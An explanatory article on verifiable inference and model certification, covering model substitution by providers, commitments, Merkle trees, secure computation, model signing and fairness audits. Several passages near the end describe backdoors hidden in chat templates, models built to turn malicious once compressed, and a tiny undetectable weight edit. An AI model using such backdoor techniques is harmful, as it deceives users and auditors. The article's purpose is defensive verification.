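# Verifiable Inference and Model Certification: Checking Deployed Models with Interactive Proofs, Hash Commitments and Secure Computation

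## Why a hosted model's answers are hard to check, and the tools that help

Verifiable inference is the part of computer security that deals with checking the output of a machine-learning model that someone else runs. Inference means running a trained model on a new input. Many people now buy it as a service, sending a question or a loan application to a company's servers and getting an answer back. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay with the company. In model certification, an outside body tests a model for some property, such as equal treatment of two groups of applicants, and signs a statement that the model passed. That statement is of little use to an applicant who cannot tell whether the certified model handled her application, so certification and verifiable inference share most of their methods.

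In *Blind Justice* (2018), Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues describe how a certificate can fail. A lender submits a mortgage model to a regulator, which certifies it for meeting a fairness condition. The lender then deploys a different model. A customer turned down by the second model sees only the refusal and can't tell which model produced it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the other's. The certified model approves 60 of every 100 applicants in the first group and 54 in the second, a ratio of 0.9. The replacement approves 60 and 36, a ratio of 0.6. No single applicant can see either ratio. Kilbertus and colleagues propose that an applicant challenge her decision, which the lender and the regulator then check against the certified model. This exposes the swap only if the two models disagree about her. If the replacement refuses the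 same 46 members of the second group as the certified model, plus 18 more, a challenge from a random refused member of that group succeeds 28% of the time (18 in 64).

One regulator has faced this problem in a case where the company disclosed the change. In 2020 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave the online lender Upstart a "no-action letter", which shielded it from fair-lending charges over its underwriting model. The arrangement included fair-lending tests and reports, which Upstart (2020) described in its application, and Upstart had to give notice of significant changes. The bureau learned that the model would change because Upstart reported in April 2022 that it would add many new variables. The bureau wanted time to review them, but Upstart asked to end the letter instead, and the bureau agreed in June. The letter did not certify the model. According to American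 Banker's *CFPB ends no-action letter with fintech lender Upstart Network* (2022), the bureau said it had not done the analysis needed to judge it.

Providers of language models have a plainer motive to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to do this by model substitution, which means answering with a different or more heavily compressed model than the one promised. A provider can serve a smaller model from the same family, store the advertised model's weights at lower precision, or reroute requests when servers are busy. It can also do this for only a fraction of requests, in which case, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, no single response is enough to detect the substitution.

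### Execution, identity and property

To trust the lender's answer, we need to know whether the server did the model's arithmetic correctly, which model it ran, and whether that model has the property the regulator tested.

Whether a provider ran the promised model, whether it ran the model correctly and whether anyone tested the model for properties such as fairness are separate questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others. A server that sells a 70-billion-parameter model but runs an 8-billion-parameter one may execute the small model without error. Malware on an honest provider's machine can alter the results of the right model. A lender can run the right model correctly even though nobody has tested it for fairness. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between verifiable inference,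 which concerns one prediction from a specified model, and verifiable testing, which concerns a score, such as accuracy, that a specified model earned on a declared test set.

A proof of correct computation does not catch the model's own mistakes. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) make this point in a footnote in their paper on SafetyNets, an early proof system for neural networks. If a model misreads 3 of 100 X-rays, an honest server can still produce valid proofs for all 100 readings, including the 3 wrong ones.

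### Who checks whom

The prover, usually the provider, runs the model and must convince others that it did so correctly. The verifier, which may be a client, an auditor or the public, checks the prover's claim. The regulator tests a model for a property and signs a certificate.

How a model can be checked depends largely on who has its weights. If everybody has them, a verifier with enough hardware can rerun the model, and a more sophisticated check is useful only for saving that work. Usually only the provider has them. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that hides the weights even from the regulator certifying them, and hides the client's data from the provider. An ordinary customer has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs, although some services also return log probabilities, the model's scores for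 the words it chose.

### Arithmetic that a stranger can check

Most proof systems work on whole numbers in a finite field rather than the rounded decimals that neural networks normally use. The usual finite field is the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where the result of every operation is replaced by its remainder after division by p. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023), a textbook on verifiable computing, gives the example 2·3² + 4 = 22, which becomes 5 when p = 17. Division also works. When p = 5, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 2, because 3·2 = 6 leaves remainder 1, so 4/3 = 4·2 = 8, which becomes 3.

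An arithmetic circuit is a computation made up only of additions and multiplications in such a field. Take one artificial neuron with inputs 4 and 1, weights 2 and 3 and bias 5, which squares its total. Its circuit has three multiplications (2·4, 3·1 and the squaring) and two additions, and the output is 16² = 256. With p = 17 the output becomes 1, which is correct in the field but useless as a prediction. Practical systems therefore use a very large prime, such as the 2⁶¹ − 1 used by Ghodsi and colleagues.

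Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. Thaler's first example is a method that Freivalds published in 1977 for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. A server returns C as the claimed product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random field element r, forms the column x = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹), and compares Cx with A(Bx).

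For example, let p = 17, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Modulo 17, the true product AB has rows (2, 5) and (9, 16). Suppose a cheating server reports the first row as (2, 6). The verifier compares 2 + 6r with 2 + 5r, which are equal only when r = 0, so the check misses the error for one of the 17 possible values of r.

A check of this kind needs completeness, meaning that an honest prover's true claim passes, and a low soundness error, which is the greatest probability that a false claim passes, however the prover behaves. For this check, the soundness error is (n − 1)/p. Five independent repetitions at p = 17 reduce an error of 1/17 to about one in 1.4 million, but a larger field is more effective. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a single check has a soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It takes some 50 million multiplications, while recomputing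 the product by the schoolbook method takes 69 billion.

This works only if the server doesn't know r when it reports C. If it knew that r would be 3, it could report (14, 1) as the first row and still pass, since 14 + 3·1 = 17 and 2 + 3·5 = 17 both leave remainder 0. The verifier must therefore make the prover fix its answer before sending the challenge. As Thaler notes, a transcript of the exchange convinces nobody else, because an outsider cannot tell whether the prover knew the challenges in advance.

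Thaler also distinguishes proofs from arguments. A proof in the strict sense is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument is secure only against one that cannot break some piece of cryptography. Most of the tools in the next part are arguments.

### Fixing a value in advance

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, which for SHA-256 is 256 bits. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. A provider that publishes a collision-resistant hash of its weights therefore cannot later produce different weights that match it. Kilbertus and colleagues use such a hash as the fingerprint of a certified model.

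A commitment is a short value that fixes a longer secret without revealing it. It must be binding, so the committer cannot later open it to a different secret, and hiding, so nobody can learn the secret from it before it is opened. A plain hash is binding but not always hiding. If a lender hashes the single word "refuse", anyone can hash "refuse" and "approve" and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by hashing the word together with a long random string and revealing the string only when opening the commitment. A whole model is too unpredictable to guess this way, but a small piece may not be, because a single 32-bit weight has only about 4.3 billion possible values. For this reason, Segal and colleagues add random values to each block in a variant of their protocol that exposes hashes of separate blocks.

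A Merkle tree commits to many values at once. Suppose a prover cuts a model's weights into four blocks and hashes each to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It hashes h₁ with h₂, hashes h₃ with h₄, then hashes those two results together to get the root, and publishes only the root. To open block 3 later, the prover sends the block, h₄ and the hash of the pair (h₁, h₂). The verifier recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches the published one. For about a million blocks, the prover sends 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, along with the block, so a verifier can inspect one block of a very large model without receiving the rest.

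A digital signature ties a message to its signer. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can feasibly create one. In the scheme of Segal and colleagues, the regulator signs the root of the model's Merkle tree together with the fairness definition and the test's thresholds. A lender cannot reuse that signature for another model, because that model would have a different root. The lender could still show a customer the signature and run a different model.

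A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that its claim is true. Thaler gives the example of Alice, who publishes the hash z of a random password and later wants to convince Bob that she is the person who published it. If she sent him the password, he could impersonate her. With a zero-knowledge proof, she convinces him that she knows a password whose hash is z, and he learns nothing else. A provider with a secret model would similarly like to prove that it knows weights with a published hash, and that these weights turn a given input into a given output, without revealing the weights. The outputs themselves may still reveal something about the weights, which zero knowledge does not prevent.

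### Computing on numbers that nobody sees whole

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Its basic technique is additive secret sharing, which Kilbertus and colleagues use to split a customer's sensitive attribute between a lender and a regulator. They work modulo 2⁶⁴, but this example uses modulo 100. To share 42, the customer picks a random number, say 77, and gives it to the regulator. The lender gets 42 − 77 = −35, which is 65 modulo 100. Each share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so neither party can learn anything about 42 from its own share. The customer can share 30 in the same way, with 91 as the random number.

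| Value | Lender's share | Regulator's share | Shares added, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 65 | 77 | 42 |
| 30 | 39 | 91 | 30 |
| 42 + 30 | 4 | 68 | 72 |

Each party got its entry in the last row by adding its own two shares. The parties exchanged no messages, which is why additions have almost no overhead.

The parties can't multiply two secret numbers by working only on their own shares. The product (65 + 77)·(39 + 91) contains the terms 65·91 and 77·39, and each needs one share from the lender and one from the regulator. A standard solution, due to Donald Beaver, is to prepare shares of two random numbers and their product in advance, say 15, 8 and 120 (which is 20 modulo 100). The parties then reveal 42 − 15 = 27 and 30 − 8 = 22, which doesn't expose 42 or 30 because 15 and 8 are random and secret. The answer is 20 + 27·8 + 22·15 + 27·22 = 1,160, or 60 modulo 100, which matches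 42·30 = 1,260. Each party can do this calculation on its own shares because every step is an addition or a multiplication by a public number. But each secret multiplication requires a new prepared triple and an exchange of messages.

The same holds for single bits, where XOR (addition without a carry) acts as addition and AND as multiplication. Cryptographers therefore measure a Boolean circuit by its number of AND gates. Adding ordinary integers in such a circuit takes some AND gates, because of the carries, but far fewer than multiplying them. Segal and colleagues give figures of 6 AND gates per bit of a 32-bit weight for adding and 185 for multiplying.

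MPC's guarantees depend on how badly the parties may behave. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, distinguish three kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may do anything. Covert security lies between these two, since a party may cheat but the protocol catches it with a fixed probability called the deterrence factor. In one covert protocol, a party prepares two encrypted copies of the circuit and the other party picks one at random to inspect. If one copy is bad, the inspection finds it half the time, so a party that cheats this way in ten separate runs has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of never being caught.

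Papers differ on which parties they assume might cheat. Segal and colleagues assume a malicious server and a semi-honest client and regulator. Evans and colleagues describe a bank whose reputation keeps it semi-honest and customers who may be malicious, because they can open accounts easily and profit from a rigged transaction. For a lender that might swap its model, the assumption Segal and colleagues make is the relevant one. Kilbertus and colleagues prove their fair-training protocol secure only against semi-honest parties that do not collude.

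Even a protocol that is secure against malicious parties does not control which inputs they supply. A lender can follow every step and still enter the wrong model, so the computation itself has to check the model against a commitment.

### Guarantee, cost and access

Methods for checking a hosted model differ in how strong a guarantee they give, how much computation they require, and how much access to the model they need. Improving one of these usually makes another worse.

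MPC's stronger guarantee requires much more computation. Segal and colleagues count 5,920 AND gates in one 32-bit multiplication, so a network with a million weights, each used once, needs about 5.9 billion for its multiplications. Evans and colleagues report a 2017 two-party protocol, secure against malicious parties, that ran a little over 800,000 AND gates per second on a local network. At that speed one prediction takes about two hours. They also report a 2016 protocol that ran over 7 billion gates per second, which would finish in under a second, but it needs three parties and is secure only if at most one of them is corrupt and that one is semi-honest. Both speeds are old, and specialised protocols avoid most of these gates, so two hours is not an estimate for current systems. Still, De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) name high overhead, especially in protecting against malicious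 parties, as a reason for MPC's limited use.

Other tools make different trade-offs between overhead and trust. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, zero-knowledge proofs offer strong verification at moderate to high overhead. Trusted hardware, a chip that isolates a computation and attests to what it ran, has low overhead but requires users to trust the chip's maker.

Verifiers have the least control over their access to the model. Cai and colleagues sort checks into those that need only the text of the answers, those that also need log probabilities and control over settings, and those that need evidence from the provider. Proofs and hardware attestations belong to the last group, so a customer cannot get them if the provider declines to produce them. Providers can also reduce the access that the second group needs. Several major providers removed or restricted a setting in their public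 interfaces after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct a model's full output scores.

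## Committing to a model so that it can be identified later

A provider's evidence is useful only if it refers to one particular model. A name such as "version 2" does not identify a particular model, because the provider can use the same name for a different one. The provider therefore first computes a short value that depends on every part of the model. Later certificates and proofs identify the model by this value.

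To compute the commitment, the provider writes out everything that affects the model's answers, in a fixed order and format. It cuts this material into blocks and hashes them into a Merkle tree. If any of the material is secret, it hashes the root again with a salt, a long random value. It then publishes the result, or gives it to the regulator, before seeing any test question or client input. Otherwise, it could pick whichever model gave the most convenient answers.

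The committed material must include a description of its format, because the same bits can stand for different numbers. The 32 bits that encode 1.0 in standard floating point encode 1,065,353,216 when read as an integer.

### What the identity has to cover

A model's answer depends on more than its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which proposes a proof system for commercial language-model services, lists what the identity of such a service should contain. The table gives the main items, each with a change that a provider could make if the identity left it out.

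| Part of the service | Change that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Weights | Answer with a smaller or older model |
| Number format | Run a 4-bit copy of 16-bit weights |
| Architecture (the sequence of operations) | Skip layers, or ignore the earlier part of a long conversation |
| Tokenizer (the table that turns text into numbered pieces and back) | Swap the entries for two words |
| Hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider puts before the user's message) | Tell the model to favour the provider's own products |
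| Sampling rule (how the service picks each word from the model's scores) | Draw repeatedly and keep the answer it prefers |

A lender can reverse a model's decisions without changing its weights by editing the tokenizer. If the tokenizer gives "approve" the number 42 and "refuse" the number 17, swapping these two entries turns the model's approvals into refusals. Changing the chat template, the fixed text that a service wraps around each message, can also alter the model's behavior. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite published backdoors that are entirely in the template.

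The sampling rule also has to cover the source of randomness. Suppose a model gives "refuse" a probability of 30%. A provider that draws up to five times and stops at the first refusal will refuse 83% of the time, even though each draw is consistent with the model's scores. Song's identity therefore includes the secret key from which the service derives its random numbers. The server also contributes a fresh random number to each request and could still try several, which Song lists among the things the system does not prevent.

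For a credit-scoring model, the equivalents are the code that turns an application into numbers and the minimum score for approval. A lender that commits only to the network could raise that minimum from 0.6 to 0.7 and still truthfully claim to run the certified weights.

### A model of one million weights

One million 32-bit weights take up 4,000,000 bytes. Suppose the provider splits them into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 weights and hashes each block with SHA-256. It then hashes the results in pairs, moving any hash without a partner up a level, until only one hash, the root, remains. Each pairing reduces the number of hashes by one, so this takes 999 more hashes, for a total of 1,999. That is close to the two per block that Segal and colleagues use in their estimate. The root is 32 bytes regardless of the model's size.

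To open one block, the provider sends the block's 4,000 bytes and one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. Ten levels are enough for 1,000 blocks, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The provider therefore sends at most 10 hashes, or 320 bytes. The verifier computes at most 11 hashes and compares the last one with the root.

| Weights per block | Blocks | Hashes to build the tree | Longest path | Bytes sent to open one block |
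|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | none | 4,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 10 hashes | 4,320 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 199,999 | 17 hashes | 584 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,999,999 | 20 hashes | 644 |

Very small blocks are a poor choice here. Using one weight per block instead of ten requires ten times as many hashes and makes each opening slightly longer.

The provider adds the remaining parts of the service to the tree as further blocks, or puts them in a second tree and hashes the two roots together.

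### Plain hashes and salted ones

For an open model, a plain hash works best. Anyone who downloads the weights can recompute the root and compare it with the published one. If two companies host the same model, their customers can see that the identities match.

For a secret model, the same ability lets an outsider test guesses. Segal and colleagues accept this risk in their protocol, which reveals the model's root to the regulator and every client. They argue that the leak should be tolerable because the weights have high entropy, meaning that they are too unpredictable to guess. A simple calculation supports this argument when the whole model is secret. An attacker who had somehow narrowed each of a million weights down to two possible values would still have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ models to try.

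The argument fails when the attacker has a short list of candidates. If a company sells an open model under its own brand, anyone could hash the public weights and find the match. Customers might welcome this, and the company could prevent it by changing a single weight. The weights might also be public and only the settings secret. With 8 possible number formats, 100 temperature settings and 1,000 candidate system prompts, there are 800,000 combinations to hash, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Prompts are especially exposed, because users often extract them from the model, and a plain hash would let them confirm that an extracted prompt was exact.

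Hashes of individual blocks leak more about a model than the root does. Compression makes the blocks easier to guess, because eight 4-bit weights together have no more possible values than one 32-bit weight. Unsalted block hashes would also show an observer which blocks changed between two versions of a model and which blocks are all zeros.

A salt defeats these tests. Song puts one 256-bit salt on the identity and another on each column of the committed weight matrix. But salting also prevents outsiders from recomputing the identity, so the provider has to reveal the salt to the regulator or prove in zero knowledge that the identity matches the model it ran. A provider could also commit to one model under two different salts and list it as both "standard" and "premium", and nobody could tell from the identities. Segal and colleagues mention that verifying the regulator's signature inside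 the secure computation, so that nobody sees the root, would also avoid the leak, but they expect this to add considerable overhead. Many proof systems replace the hash tree with a polynomial commitment, which fixes the weights in a form better suited to proofs about arithmetic.

### Updates, fine-tunes and compressed copies

In the million-weight example, changing one weight means recomputing at most 11 hashes, so giving the updated model a new identity takes little computation. The old certificate does not carry over to the updated model, and testing that model takes substantial work.

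If the regulator signs an identity that includes the hidden prompt, every edit to the prompt voids the certificate, but if it signs the weights alone, the provider can change the model's behaviour through the prompt. In Song's design, one part of the identity commits to the weights and another to the prompts and sampling key, so a prompt change leaves the weight commitment as it was. However, the current version still reruns its setup proof after each such change, and for a model with 0.6 billion parameters that proof took about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

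Many fine-tuned models consist of a base model and an adapter, a small set of extra weights. In IBM's *granitelib core r1.0*, a collection of adapters for the company's Granite models, each adapter has its own signature file covering everything in its directory. Identifying the running combination requires both the base model's root and the adapter's.

Providers also serve the same model in several number formats, and each format needs its own root. A list of roots does not show that one file is a faithful compression of another. Liu and Tsai measured how often an outsider could establish this for models that people download and run themselves. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models. For the 198 that contained a model file, they checked whether the publisher had recorded enough for someone else to reproduce the compressed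 file byte for byte.

None had. In 148 cases the original weights and any calibration data were obtainable, and only a full record of the software build that did the compression was missing. The GGUF format has no field for such a record.

The build matters because compilers can order rounding steps differently, and the resulting small differences change the compressed weights the software writes. For example, a program computing 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 with three significant digits gets 1.23 − 1.23 = 0 if it rounds the product first, but 0.0021 if it rounds only after the subtraction.

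Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the 4-bit and 8-bit files for four repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of the eight files, an 8-bit one. When they added the compiler's rounding setting and the publisher's recipe for which parts to keep at higher precision, seven matched on ordinary PC processors. The eighth came from an older release of the software, and they never found the build that made it. They also could not recreate the calibration data for one model, and using their own version changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. A publisher therefore has to ship the original data and commit to its hash.

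Much of this is fixable. One compiler setting made the 4-bit output identical on the two processor types tested and worsened the model's text prediction by 0.06%, which was within the measurement error. As of September 2026, the compression software did not use this setting by default.

Accepting an approximate match instead of an exact one is risky because a small edit can change a model's answers. Liu and Tsai edited one row of a model's vocabulary table so that it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every edit was too small for their statistical tests to detect. Checking a random sample of blocks can also miss small changes. If an attacker alters 100 of 1,000 blocks, recreating 10 random blocks finds the tampering 65% of the time, but if the attacker alters only one block, the chance is 1%.

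Even an exact match does not show that the compressed model is safe. Researchers have built full-precision models that behave well until someone compresses them, which activates a backdoor. The recreated file still matches because the provider did compress the model as claimed. A regulator therefore needs to test the model in the format that the provider will serve.

### Who signs models now

The main effort to standardise model identities comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced its signing tool in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the format, which consists of a list with one hash for each file, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, and a single signature over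 the whole list. A user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

The publisher can sign with an ordinary long-lived key, but the project recommends Sigstore, a signing system that doesn't require one. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it works. The publisher proves who they are and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The system records the signature in a log that others can monitor, so an insider who signs an unauthorised model in the company's name leaves a trace.

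NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint it publishes on Hugging Face, although its instructions for users still describe signing as experimental. Google's Kaggle has worked with the project to sign models automatically when their authors upload them. In July 2026, the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* that frameworks such as PyTorch did not yet check signatures when loading a model, so users had to run the check themselves or trust the hub. Version 2 of the format is meant to hold further signed statements in the same file, such as "model B is a quantization of model A". Such a statement could record Liu and Tsai's missing link, but nobody could test it without the build details.

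These signatures help someone who has the files, but a customer who sends a question to a server has no files to hash. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif points out that Sigstore does not cover a model's outputs and that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

### Proving which version is running

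In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) for more than 100 researchers and engineers. Participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. The organisers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), calls this "both technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful". With such proof, an auditor could tell whether the running model was the one that outsiders had evaluated, and a developer could detect tampering by its own staff. But the report notes that many of the approaches discussed were not ready for wide deployment.

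Its example of a developer with such a motive is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had publicly committed to a "prototype of provable inference" that would sign a model's outputs in a way that ties them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap set a target of 15 May 2026, which the company later moved to 30 September to put the resources into broader security work. On 19 October, it reported a working prototype that verifies, on its live service, that a given set of weights produced the outputs. While building it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which revealed one rare and harmless fault. The company now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to protect the token stream and the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

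Anthropic's system can detect when an intruder or employee swaps a model's weights. It gives less assurance to a customer who suspects Anthropic, because Anthropic holds the signing keys and runs the check. That customer would need a published identity for the model and a check that she or an auditor could run. The roadmap's public goals include neither.

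## Testing a hidden model for fairness and signing the result

A commitment identifies a model but doesn't show whether its decisions are fair. To find out, a regulator has to run the model on test cases, but everyone involved has information to protect. A lender, for example, wants to keep its model's weights secret. The regulator needs to keep the test cases from the lender, which could otherwise tune its model to them. The people whose records are used may not want to tell either party their race or religion.

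Kilbertus and colleagues designed a scheme to check a model's fairness while keeping people's sensitive attributes private. A lender that wants to avoid direct discrimination should not ask applicants for their race. But other data, such as driving habits in car insurance, can act as a proxy for race, and measuring the effect requires data on who belongs to which group. Each person sends the regulator their ordinary data and secret-shares the sensitive attribute between the lender and the regulator. The lender enters its weights into a secure computation, which checks fairness and hashes the weights. Both parties learn whether the model passed, and neither sees anyone's race.

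On a laptop, certification took between 0.25 and 0.83 seconds for datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, not counting preparation the parties can do in advance. Training a fair model from scratch under the same protection took 1 to 111 minutes. However, the models were small logistic regressions with at most 62 inputs. Such a model adds up a person's weighted inputs and approves them if the total is above zero.

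Kilbertus and colleagues want one group's approval rate to be at least some percentage, such as 80%, of the other's, but their fairness check doesn't compute any decisions. It tests whether the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the model's total score stays under a fixed limit. Dividing every weight by 100 also divides the covariance by 100 but changes no applicant's decision, so a lender could pass the check without making its approvals any fairer. One of the three training methods that Kilbertus and colleagues tried met the limit by shrinking the weights. To prevent this, a regulator would have to fix the scale of the weights or count actual approvals.

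### From predictions to a signed hash

Segal and colleagues count the decisions. Their test only runs the model on inputs, so it works for any kind of model. It measures a fairness gap, which is the largest difference between any two groups in some rate. They use three such rates:

| Definition | Rate compared between groups |
|---|---|
| Overall risk equality | Wrong predictions among everyone |
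| Equalised odds | Wrong predictions among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay |
| Demographic parity | A given prediction, such as approval |

A lender that approves 60% of one group and 54% of another has a demographic-parity gap of 0.06. The regulator picks a threshold ε for the gap and a probability δ of wrongly certifying a model whose gap exceeds ε.

1. The regulator publishes its public key. It collects test people, with each person's group and true outcome, and tells the lender how many there are.
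2. The lender enters its weights into a secure computation and the regulator enters the test people. The computation runs the model on each person and records one bit for whether the prediction was right.
3. It adds up the bits in each group and checks whether the gap is small enough, given the number of people tested.
4. It also hashes the weights. The regulator receives the hash and a single bit, pass or fail.
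5. If the model passed, the regulator signs the hash together with ε, δ and the name of the fairness definition.

The model must be hashed in the same computation that tests it. Otherwise the lender could enter one model for testing and hash another. The regulator learns the network's architecture, because the secure protocols that Segal and colleagues consider hide only the weights.

Running the model inside the computation also stops the lender from editing individual answers, since changing very few of them can be enough to pass a small audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers an ordinary audit, in which the provider sees the questions and sends back predictions. With 200 people in each of two groups, a provider whose gap is 0.01 over the threshold needs to change only two answers to pass. The paper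 proposes a remedy that needs fewer resources than running the whole test under encryption. The provider labels a much larger set of cases, and the auditor then fetches the answers it wants through private information retrieval, a method for reading a database entry without revealing which one. A provider that doesn't know which answers count has to falsify many more of them, and an auditor who already knows a few of the true answers is more likely to catch it.

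### How many people the test needs

A measured gap is only an estimate, so the test must leave room for sampling error. If EFG is the empirical fairness gap, the one measured on the test people, Segal and colleagues certify a model when EFG is below ε and every group has at least m people, where

m = 2/(ε − EFG)² × ln(2·|G|·|Y|/δ)

Here |G| is the number of groups and |Y| the number of possible labels.

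The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to fall from the true average. Suppose EFG is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. That leaves a margin of 0.05, which is split equally between the two groups being compared, so each group's measured error rate may be off by up to 0.025. If every measured rate is within 0.025 of the true rate, no two true rates can differ by more than 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.1.

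With 100 groups, two labels and δ = 0.2, the first factor is 800 and the logarithm is ln 2,000, or 7.60, so each group needs 6,081 people. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the estimate for a given group is off by more than 0.025 is then at most 0.001, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 groups is at most 0.1.

Segal and colleagues give a figure of about 6,800 for this example because they use ln(2·|G|/δ²) there instead of the logarithm in the rule they prove. Here ln(2·|G|/δ²) is ln 5,000, or 8.52, which gives 6,814. The discrepancy is only 12% and errs on the safe side.

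The whole test needs 100 × 6,081 = 608,100 secure inferences (681,400 with the larger figure). For a network with a million weights, at about 5.9 billion AND gates per prediction, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ gates. Evaluating them would take about six days with the three-party protocol from 2016 and about 140 years with the 2017 protocol that withstands malicious parties, though specialised protocols need far fewer gates. Hashing the weights adds almost nothing, since it is done only once. Segal and colleagues regard the overhead as less critical because certification happens only once, but a lender that retrains its model every quarter would have to repeat the certification every quarter.

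The required number rises quickly as the measured gap approaches the threshold. At a gap of 0.09, each group would need about 152,000 people instead of 6,081. The regulator has to gather the test people before it knows the gap, and the protocol has it calculate the minimum by assuming a gap of zero, which gives 1,521 people per group. With only that many, a model passes only if its measured gap is practically zero, so the regulator would do better to plan for the largest gap it expects from an acceptable model. It can't keep adding people until the model passes, because the guarantee holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

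Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. With a δ of 0.2, an unfair model has up to a 20% chance of passing. If a lender could submit ten unfair models, each tested on new people, the chance of at least one passing could be as high as 89% under the guarantee. The true probability is probably far lower, since Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound, but a regulator should still limit the number of attempts or lower δ for each one.

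### Which models passed

Segal and colleagues tried the test on six datasets, with δ = 0.05 and thresholds of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 for the gap in error rates. They ran it without the secure computation to see whether the statistics were workable. On three datasets they also trained a deliberately biased model by including fewer examples from the smallest combination of group and label.

| Dataset and task | Groups | Gap, usual training | Gap, biased training | Strictest threshold passed after usual training |
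|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender from a face | Ethnicity | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| Coloured MNIST, low or high digit | Red or white ink | 0.001 | 0.450 | 0.05 |
| UTKFace, gender from a face | Ethnicity | 0.012 | 0.093 | 0.075 |
| LFW, gender from a face | Ethnicity | 0.049 | not trained | none |
| TIMIT, gender from a voice | Dialect | 0.040 | not trained | none |
| Adult Income, high or low income | Gender | 0.108 | not trained | none |

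Five of the six ordinary models had a measured gap below 0.05, but only two could be certified at that threshold. The other three failed because their test sets had too few people. LFW's smaller group had 559 images, and with a measured gap of 0.049 it would have needed about ten million to pass at 0.05. The regulator receives only one bit, pass or fail, so it can't tell whether a model failed because it is biased or because the sample was too small.

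The UTKFace pass at 0.075 is narrow. Based on the dataset's description, the smaller group should have about 2,260 test images, but the rule as stated requires 2,557. The pass seems to depend on leaving out the factor |Y|, which lowers the requirement to 2,208. Leaving it out is valid for overall error rates, because the proof then only has to cover each group once.

Accuracy was a poor guide to bias. The biased UTKFace model was right 88.6% of the time, against 89.8% for the ordinary one, but its gap was almost eight times as large. The biased CelebA model's gap of 0.034 was too large to certify at 0.05 with the images available. If the regulator signed a threshold of 0.075 instead, about 6,000 images per group would be enough to certify this biased model, and the certificate would be correct, because the model's gap is probably below 0.075.

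### When the provider already knows the test data

Labelled data is expensive, and a regulator may have only a public dataset. A provider could then train a model to memorise those cases and treat them fairly while treating everyone else differently. To counter this, Segal and colleagues have the provider fix its model first. The regulator then randomly rotates, crops, partly blanks out or adds noise to each image, so that the model is tested on images it has not seen before.

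This works only under an assumption that Segal and colleagues call detectable fairness. The assumption is that, for some threshold α, any model whose gap on the altered data is at most α also has a true gap of at most ε. If this is true, the sample-size rule applies with α in place of ε. Segal and colleagues don't prove the assumption for any class of models, and they could not work out α in advance.

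Biased models had clearly larger gaps on the altered images than ordinary models did. The gaps for ordinary and biased models were 0.027 and 0.139 on UTKFace, 0.007 and 0.340 on the coloured digits, and 0.010 and 0.033 on CelebA. But no single α fits all the datasets. An ordinary UTKFace model trained on half the data had a gap of 0.036, larger than that of the biased CelebA model. A regulator would have to train its own fair and unfair models on each dataset to choose α.

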